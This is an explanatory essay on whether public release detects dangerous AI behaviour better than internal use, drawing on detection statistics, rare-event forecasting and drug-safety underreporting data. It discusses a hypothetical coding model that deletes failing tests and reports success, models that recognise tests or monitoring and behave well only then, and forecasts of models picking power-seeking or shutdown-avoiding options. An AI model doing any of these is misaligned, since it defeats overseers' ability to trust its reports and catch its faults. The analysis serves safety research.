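# Public deployment as a way of detecting dangerous AI behaviour

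## What is being compared: internal use, limited release and public release

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test each new model before they sell access to it, but the tests do not catch everything. A model may deceive a user, destroy files or give help with a weapon only in circumstances that no tester thought to set up. People then discover the behaviour, if they ever do, while using the model for something else. How much they discover, who learns of it and how soon depend largely on who has access. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few outside partners or release it to the public.

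The argument for using public deployment to detect dangerous behaviour is that more people, making more unusual requests, encounter more of what a model can do wrong. The objection is that those people, and others around them, bear the harm. How much internal use, limited release and public release each reveal is a separate question from whether a developer should release a model to learn about it, and has to be answered first.

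### The three arrangements

Internal use, or internal deployment, means that the company that built a model uses it for real work and gives no outsiders access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it in nearly the same way. Limited release gives access only to selected outside organisations or testers. Public release, or public deployment, gives access to anyone who signs up or pays, through an app or a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model.

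One line of Anthropic models went through all three in 2026. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic said it was used heavily inside the company and released to certain customers, but not to the public. Those customers included the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many people depend on. In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and kept Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, for a limited release.

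Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define internal deployment more broadly in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They include any model that a developer gives privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This is reasonable because a model that helps to train its successor can do damage in that role whether or not outsiders also use it. For detection, though, it matters a great deal whether outsiders can observe the same model, and the narrower definition separates the models they can observe from those they can't.

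Internal use is easy to confuse with evaluation, since both happen before release. An evaluation is a test that someone sets up to measure what a model can do or tends to do, and they examine the results for that. In internal use, staff give the model real work, such as fixing a bug, and nobody is looking for bad behaviour in particular. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) before opening the model to wide internal use. The distinction also matters legally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists, among the gaps in current rules, a blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which can let a system in daily operational use escape its obligations.

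Evaluations are also weakened by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would at work, which would make a clean result poor evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on this problem as part of its argument that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. Real requests from users, inside or outside the company, avoid some of this problem.

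### What differs between them

A company like Anthropic or OpenAI has thousands of staff, while its public products have many millions of users. Staff are also rather alike. Many are technical people who know how models work and what to avoid, whereas the public includes children, patients, fraudsters and people who write in languages that nobody on the testing team reads. Stix and colleagues describe cases in which only some teams, or only the company's leaders, have access to an internal model, and they add that its users may themselves be AI systems. When one AI system instructs another, there may be no person present to notice an unexpected result.

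Internal use can involve different kinds of tasks from public use. An internal model may be able to read and change the company's own code, run experiments on its computing clusters and help to prepare the next model. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence in 2025 of what permissions developers actually gave, but there is now somewhat more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model heavily for coding and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools and little supervision. A member of the public cannot ask a chatbot to edit its successor's training code, so a hundred million extra users would not reveal a tendency to tamper with that code.

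Safeguards are the filters, refusals and limits that a developer puts around a model. Stix and colleagues expected them to be weaker on models used inside the company, partly because safeguards often reduce what a model can do and partly because a company's reputation depends on what customers see. Developers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Much of this was conjecture at the time, but a later case shows how much safeguards can vary with how people access a model. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on about 133 million chats with the company's contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

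Safeguards prevent harm, but they also make it harder to detect how a model would behave without them. Users of Fable 5 can see how the model behaves with its filters on, but they learn little about what the same model would do in biology without them. People with access to Mythos 5 are better placed to see that.

The developer has better access to records of a model's behaviour than outsiders do. It can log what the model did in internal use and in most public use, though contracts with some business customers limit what it keeps. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor internal work with automated systems, usually other AI models, that read the records of a model's activity and flag suspect cases for people to review. Outsiders cannot read those logs, but public release adds a second set of records, the conversations that users can save, compare and publish without asking anyone. Limited release adds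 fewer of these, and a confidentiality agreement may cover them.

### How a behaviour comes to light

Suppose a coding model, when it cannot fix a program that fails a test, very occasionally deletes the test and reports success. Six things have to happen before the public learns of this behaviour, and any of them might not happen.

1. The behaviour occurs. The model has to meet a failing test that it cannot repair. If the company's engineers keep tidy code and hand over easy jobs, that may never happen in-house.
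2. Someone notices. The model's summary reads "all tests pass", and an engineer in a hurry reads only the summary.
3. Someone records or reports it. An engineer who spots the missing test puts it back, grumbles to a colleague and carries on.
4. Someone recognises a pattern. Engineers on three teams each file a complaint, and three managers each close one as a freak event.
5. Someone traces it to a model. The team ran two models that week along with an automatic clean-up script, and the script gets the blame.
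6. People outside the company learn of it. The developer finds the cause, corrects it in the next version and never mentions it.

The order in the list is not strict. Once a model is public, a user can post a picture of the deleted test on the first day, so outsiders know of the event long before anyone sees a pattern in it.

The chain also tends to break in different places under different arrangements. Inside the company, tracing is fairly easy because staff can look up which version ran and what it did. The chain is more likely to break at its first or last step, because a small and uniform group of users may never trigger the behaviour, and the company may keep quiet if they do. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a deleted test is far too minor to count as one. In public use, the behaviour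 has many more chances to occur and nobody can keep it secret for long. But the user who sees it often cannot tell which version of the model was running, and cannot see whether it happened to anyone else.

For any piece of evidence, it therefore matters who detected the behaviour. Developer detection is what the company that built the model finds out through its staff, monitors, tests and the complaints it receives. Outsider detection is what anyone else finds out, including users, independent researchers, journalists and regulators. Partners in a limited release are outsiders, but they may have signed an agreement about what they can publish, so their findings sometimes reach only the developer.

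A developer may know of a problem that outsiders don't, and vice versa. The lapse in Anthropic's filters ended in April 2026, and the company described it in a risk report on 14 August. A criminal who discovers that a public model will help with fraud, meanwhile, has good reason not to tell the developer. Public release also affects whether problems get fixed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that companies often improve a released system once its problems become visible, and that internal deployment removes the pressure to do so. A developer may still correct a fault that only it knows about, but nobody outside can check that it has.

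### Why drugs and medical devices are a natural comparison

Medicine has had a similar arrangement for decades. A drug company tests a new medicine on volunteers, often a few thousand at most. After a regulator approves it, far more people take it, including very old people and people already taking several other drugs. Makers of devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps also sell to large numbers of patients after limited testing. In both fields, much of what people learn afterwards starts from spontaneous reports. A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm sent in, outside any planned study, by someone who happened to notice it, such as a nurse who sees an odd rash. Regulators and manufacturers search these reports for a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation but doesn't prove the cause.

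A user who complains that a chatbot deleted a test is making a spontaneous report, whether or not a form for it exists. Such complaints have the same weaknesses as other spontaneous reports. Most spontaneous reporting systems miss many of the events that occur. The reports also don't include the number of uses or users among which the events occurred, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone.

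The comparison with drugs fails in two important ways. First, a drug company cannot watch each tablet at work, while an AI developer can examine a large share of what its model does and so calculate how often problems occur. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that rare problem cases in internal use made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Second, an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

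### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Companies do not release every model as soon as they finish it, so they can look for dangerous behaviour during internal use as well as after public release. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, described months inside the company as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that GPT-4 was released about seven months after the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training. They give ten months for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

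Recent estimates of the usual gap are informed guesses that range from about two and a half months to six, and they do not all measure the same thing. In May 2026, Buck and Anders asked how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much that is useful for safety as they would from a job at a leading company. Their median guess was 2.5 months. This figure covers information in general and assumes a well-connected researcher who hears plenty of gossip, so most people are further behind. They also believed that competition was pushing companies to release quickly. About a month later, *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public models would probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

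Mythos Preview fits the longer estimate better. *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared four months after internal use began, and the model was still not public. Outsiders did have some information, because Anthropic had published test results about a month into internal use, as Buck and Anders point out. The time between internal use and public release can also be a poor guide to how much more capable internal models are than public ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined results from several cybersecurity tests into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release to the public, was two or three months ahead. The internal model also changes during development. The version that went to Glasswing partners in April was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint, a copy saved partway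 through development.

Time is only one source of the gap. *Model access for third parties* also lists safeguards, prices, usage limits and the special tuning that staff can apply. The most serious source it lists is models that are never released. It said the Mythos generation could plausibly be the last to reach the public widely, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1. Some individual models are never released, however, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also raises, and their lag cannot be measured in months. One is Model 2, which Anthropic was using heavily in August. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and credited this one with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

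There are reasons to expect more of this. Of the twenty participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is tiny, but the motive participants described is plausible: a company that keeps such a model to itself can speed up its own research without helping its rivals. Safety fears may also discourage release. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies worry some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. By contrast, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that developers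 should have to deploy a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one.

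## The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Patel's proposal of 90 days of public deployment makes sense only if the public would find something in that time that the company's own staff would miss. That depends partly on how many times people use the model, how often the behaviour occurs, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it.

### The detection formula

Let n be the number of uses, where a use is one conversation or one task. Let p be the fraction of uses in which the behaviour occurs, and r the probability that a person or a monitor notices an occurrence and reports it. If half of users notice a deleted test and 12% of those report it, r is 6%.

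The expected number of occurrences is n × p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That comes to one harmful answer a day on average. Only a fraction r of occurrences lead to a report, so the expected number of reports, λ, is:

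λ = n × p × r

If each use independently leads to a report with probability pr, the chance that n uses lead to no reports is (1 − pr)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one report is 1 minus this. When pr is tiny and n is large, (1 − pr)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−λ), where λ = npr is the average number of reports and e is about 2.718. By the same calculation, a model that produces one harmful answer a day on average will produce none on about 37% of days.

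A single complaint is easy to dismiss as a freak event, so it is also useful to know the chance of several. The Poisson formula, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of exactly j reports as e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!, where j! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j. To get the chance of at least k reports, add up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1, and subtract the total from 1:

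P(at least k reports) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For at least one report, this is just 1 − e^(−λ).

### What a clean record rules out

In practice a company doesn't know p, but it can estimate how common a behaviour it hasn't yet seen could be. Drug companies do this with the rule of three when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. If an event has not occurred in n uses, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

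The rule follows from the formula for no events. The rate p at which n clean uses would have only a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Ten million clean uses are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about three in ten million.

Showing that a failure is very rare therefore takes a great many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider models that succeed 99.999% of the time, and point out that measuring such a low failure rate by ordinary sampling takes a prohibitive amount of computing. By the rule of three, a tester would need 300,000 runs without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities down to one in a billion, for which a tester would need three billion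 runs.

The rule also assumes that people notice and report every event. If they notice and report only a fraction r of events, the bound rises to 3/(n × r). *Missing data as data* gives an example from crime statistics. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% answer, zero reports are much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long.

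### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 10 million uses. Inside the company, staff give it 10 million tasks, and a monitor catches 80% of occurrences. In public, people have a billion conversations with it. The table compares the internal monitor with three ways someone might detect the behaviour in public. The 6% reporting rate is similar to the rate researchers have measured for drug reactions, and a rate of one in 1,000 is a pessimistic alternative.

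| Who detects it | Expected occurrences | Share detected and reported | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on internal use | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 55% | 5% |
| Public users | 100 | 6% | 6 | 99.8% | 94% |
| Public users who rarely report | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Monitor on public use | 100 | 80% | 80 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

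The expected number of reports is proportional to the number of uses multiplied by the share of occurrences that people report, so a hundred times as many uses produces no more reports if that share is a hundred times smaller. In this example, the public is more likely to produce a report than the company's internal monitor, which covers 10 million tasks, only if users report more than one occurrence in 125.

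But even a perfect monitor would raise the chance of detection only from 55% to 63%, because there is a 37% chance that the behaviour never occurs in the 10 million internal tasks. The chance of detection is highest in the last row of the table because it combines the scale of public deployment with a developer's monitor, though the developer may then be the only one who finds out.

The same figures give average detection times if each set of uses is spread evenly over Patel's 90 days. At a 6% reporting rate, the first user report would arrive after 15 days and the third after 45 days. At one report per 1,000 occurrences, the first would take about two and a half years. The internal monitor would catch its first case after 112 days, and a monitor on public traffic would do so after about one day.

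If nobody reported the behaviour in a billion public conversations, that would also be weaker evidence of safety than 10 million internally monitored tasks with no flags. By the rule of three, if the internal monitor flags nothing, the behaviour could still occur in about one use in 2.7 million, or 375 times in a billion public conversations. If the public reports nothing, and the reporting rate is one in 1,000, the behaviour could be as common as three in a million, with 3,000 unreported occurrences in a billion conversations.

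### Where the formula can mislead

The example assumes that p is the same inside the company and outside it, which is often wrong. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with a person in a mental health crisis, and one in 1,000 public conversations is of this kind. For public use, p is then one in 10 million, as in the table. Inside the company, where engineers use the model to write code, such conversations might never happen. In that case p is zero, and the staff could run 10 billion tasks without learning anything about this behaviour.

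Small differences in wording can change p enormously. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 innocuous paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several other models were to comply with each version. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer was about five in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for one paraphrase. People who all phrase their requests in much the same way could miss a weakness like this for a very long time.

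Deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, gets much closer to the mix of requests in public use, but it can't cover new uses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that old conversations may not reveal risks that come from a model's new abilities.

The Poisson formula also assumes that events are independent, but failures often come in clusters. For example, a company might build a product around instructions that happen to trigger the same fault every time a customer uses it. If the 100 public occurrences all come from five such customers, each with a 6% chance of ever reporting the problem, the chance of at least one report falls from 99.8% to 27%. Clustering can also help, because someone who sees a fault twenty times is more likely to complain than someone who sees it once. But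 the number of people who encounter a fault is often a better guide to detection than the number of times it occurs.

Slow harms call for a different measure of exposure. If a chatbot gradually makes some people dependent on it over six months, a monitor may find nothing to flag in any single conversation. The relevant measure is the number of people who have used the model for at least six months, which is still zero three months after release, however many people have signed up. Drug researchers often measure exposure in person-years, which can hide this problem. Thirty-six thousand patients who take a drug for a month provide 3,000 person-years of data, as do 3,000 patients who take it for a year, but only the second group can reveal a harm that takes six months to appear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) lists short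 follow-up among the reasons why a trial may find no sign of a real side effect.

Many harms also look like things that happen without AI, such as people losing files, writing buggy code or making bad medical decisions. Suppose a developer receives about 400 complaints a month about lost files, most of them due to user error. That number will vary by about 20 (the square root of 400) from month to month by chance, so six extra complaints caused by a new model would not stand out. A hundred times the traffic would make the harm stand out only ten times as clearly, because the extra complaints would grow a hundredfold and the random variation tenfold.

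The rarer a condition normally is, the more strongly each case suggests that a drug caused it, but a trial may be far too small to find any cases. Hammad and colleagues describe a trial in which 6,000 patients take a drug suspected of causing liver failure for six months, and none of them develops it. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold. When cases appear after a drug goes on sale, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating the probability that so many would occur by chance, given the background rate and the number of people exposed. It also suggests repeating the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases.

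The last row of the table looks better than it should because monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Among a billion conversations it would raise 100,000 false alarms and 80 true ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,250 flagged conversations to find one real case. At the same error rate, internal use would produce only about 1,000 false alarms, which a small team could read in full. To detect anything in the public traffic, the developer would need many more reviewers or a good way of ranking the flags.

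The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of monitoring. The formula treats p and r as separate, so better monitoring raises r and leaves p unchanged. But if a model can recognise monitored situations and behaves well in them, p falls to zero where r is high. A hundred times more traffic would then add occurrences only in unmonitored conversations. Public conversations have an advantage here, since Williams and colleagues found that models identify them as tests much less often than standard evaluations. Users also sometimes notice damage that a monitor misses. But a model that acts only on rare opportunities, and also hides its actions from users, could remain undetected through any number of conversations.

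### Forecasting from a small sample

Since testing a model a billion times is too expensive, researchers have tried to predict rare behaviour from much smaller samples. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. Their method relies on a model's responses being partly random, so a model that refuses a request on the first try may comply on the thousandth. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

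Jones and colleagues define a request's elicitation probability, here written q, as the chance that a single response to it shows a given behaviour. Even when the behaviour never appears in a test, the values of q show how close each request came to producing it. The method has three steps.

1. Estimate q for every request in the test and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q, and it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
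2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, ln S(ψ) is often close to a straight line at the top end, so that ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.
3. Extend the line. The score that only one request in n will exceed is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

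In a test of 1,000 requests, the ten highest scores are the top 1%. A developer can extend the line through them to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 requests will be. The forecasts also give the chance that at least one of n requests leads to a bad response. This is the same quantity as 1 − e^(−λ) when every occurrence counts, except that each request has its own probability.

To test the method, the researchers had a model without safeguards write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how the models would respond to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives this figure. The paper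 also gives a lower figure of 72% for forecasts about the worst request. The average error of those forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of them must have missed by more than a factor of 100. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

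They also tested whether different instructions from a developer could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no instruction in the small sample had pushed that probability above one half. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. Choosing a harmful option on a questionnaire is also very different from taking the action.

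A bigger limit is that the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion conversations would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they couldn't check this. Another is that they drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method would work when the public asks for things that the testers didn't.

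In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven open models, using prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to show a large error. They show mathematically that this can happen when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. The line then describes only the common prompts, and if those carry little information about the rare kind, a better way of drawing the line won't help. They propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict from ordinary ones. This worked well in small experiments, but nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

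Other methods make rare failures easier to sample instead of extrapolating to them. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, sample from that copy, and then correct for how much less likely the original model was to give each response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and for most leading models only the developer has them. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. They move towards the rare event in stages, estimate at each stage how likely a slightly worse response is, and multiply the results. They have tried this only on excessively long and repetitive answers, and they warn that their estimates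 apply to artificial prompts and don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

All of these methods also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. A developer can estimate the chance that a model will explain how to make a particular poison, because the developer knows what such an answer looks like. It could also estimate the chance that a coding model will delete failing tests, but only after somebody had thought of that behaviour or seen it happen. Users don't have this problem, since a person who finds a test missing can complain without having imagined that a model would delete it.

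## How much drug safety reporting catches, and how late

Doctors and patients have sent in complaints of this kind about medicines since the 1960s, and researchers have measured how many harms the complaints reveal and how long that takes. The 6% reporting rate in the worked example is a median from this research, and the underlying rates vary so much that it is a poor guide to any particular harm.

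### Why trials miss harms

The pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals mostly enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to a Medical Xpress (2017) summary of research by Downing and colleagues. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 people taking it in a trial will be seriously harmed. Six months is also too short to detect harms that develop slowly. Trial participants are often younger than the eventual patients, have fewer other illnesses and take fewer other drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen.

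### From patient to regulator

Suppose a woman on a new blood pressure drug comes out in blisters. She can report this to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* defines the manufacturer's report as "expedited" if the reaction is serious and the drug's labelling doesn't mention it. The FDA codes the symptoms in standard medical terms and stores the report in its FAERS database. The FDA began absorbing FAERS into a larger platform in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026).

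Reports of suspected drug reactions can be lost before they reach a national centre. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023) found that health workers in one municipality in Ghana recorded more than 1,200 suspected reactions between 2015 and 2019, but only 36 reports reached the national centre. Nearly all the rest came from public health programmes such as school deworming, and the municipal health office received them but never forwarded them. Health workers had already noticed and recorded these reactions, so greater vigilance would not have prevented the loss. The reports that did arrive took a median of 41 days.

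### What share of reactions people report

To count unreported drug reactions, researchers need a source of information that doesn't depend on anyone sending in a report. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive searches, in hospitals or general practices for example, with those that had reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

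In five of the general practice studies, doctors reported serious reactions more reliably, with median under-reporting of 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each followed a particular severe reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is one of the most severe drug reactions. The skin comes away in sheets, as if burned, and many patients die. Canada's monitoring programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues estimated from hospital discharge records that there had been 674 cases, so doctors had reported about 4%. The 674 is uncertain because hospitals filed the disease under a code that also covered other conditions. But 14 burn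 centres alone had admitted 250 cases, and 25 reports would be only 10% of those.

Canada has since required hospitals to report serious reactions. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from a heart and lung hospital in Quebec and found 302 serious adverse events between 2018 and 2021. They found no evidence that the hospital had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect in December 2019. Under the new law, the hospital reported 76 other events from about 32,000 stays. At the sample's rate, those stays would have included around 20,000 serious events. Drugs may not have caused many of these, because many of the patients were already seriously ill and Canada's broad definition counts any worsening in a patient on medication unless another cause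 is shown. But even if drugs caused only a tenth of the events, the hospital reported fewer than 4% of that tenth.

American vaccine reporting does much better. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues divided reports per dose by actual cases per dose, which they took from the linked vaccination and medical records of about nine million people. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS captured 13% to 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Earlier research estimated that it captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine and under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Some of these percentages are based on very little data. The 64%, for a human papillomavirus vaccine, comes from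 a comparison with a single confirmed case in 2.8 million doses.

Estimates for FAERS vary just as widely. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) estimates that between 0.01% and 44% of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, were reported, depending on the side effect. For biologics (drugs made from living cells) and drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one, the number of serious events reported was roughly 20% to 33% of the minimum the researchers expected. A few of their results exceeded 100%, so the expected numbers must be rough.

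Mild and familiar reactions are the least likely to be reported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares spontaneous reports about a glaucoma drug with what 246 patients said when the researchers' employer, a Mexican maker of eye drops, telephoned them. Per dose, the calls turned up about 17,000 times as many reactions. All 94 reactions from the calls were mild, and four out of five were eye irritation. Only three were not already on the drug's label, compared with 19 of the 75 spontaneous reports.

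For a public AI model, then, r in the detection formula could plausibly be anything from one in many thousands to more than a half. Users would probably be most likely to report something alarming and unfamiliar, which is also what a developer most needs to hear about, but they can only report harms they recognise.

### Why people do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety researcher, listed "seven deadly sins" to explain why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, and researchers still use versions of his list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. Ignorance, which includes the belief that only serious reactions are worth reporting, came up in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%. Fear of looking foolish for reporting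 a mere suspicion came up in 45%. The share of health workers who gave each reason was much lower. In the studies that measured ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. Survey respondents may also be more willing to give some reasons than others.

There is less research on underreporting by patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found 13 studies. Many patients in these studies didn't know they could report a reaction or thought it was the doctor's job. In three of the studies, people with more education were more likely to report. Harms that fall mainly on people with less education may therefore be harder to see in the reports.

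Getting more reports is easier than getting more useful ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of reports per patient with a prescription rose 2.4-fold between 2012 and 2021. Most of the rise came in 2018, just after a new rule required drug companies to forward non-serious reports to the European database. The rate of serious reports stayed about the same until 2020 and then fell slightly. A chatbot company that added a prominent complaint button might likewise see total reports rise without a rise in reports of serious problems.

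### How long it takes

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% of them had a new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety communication. There were 123 of these events, and only three were withdrawals. Medical Xpress reported that a drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

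Cancer drugs approved on early evidence seem to show problems sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs, approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, with the first action coming after a median of 2.2 years. That 69% includes ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so comparing the two studies' figures doesn't show that these drugs are twice as risky.

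Withdrawals take much longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) searched the world literature for the first report of each reaction that later led to a drug being withdrawn in at least one country.

| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
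| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Much of the delay came after a case had been published, and an early first report did not lead to faster action. A withdrawal in one country often did not lead to withdrawals elsewhere, as 179 of the drugs left the market in only one country and only 43 left it worldwide. Delays look shorter for newer drugs partly because the data end in 2013, so a drug launched in 2000 could enter the list only if it was withdrawn within 13 years.

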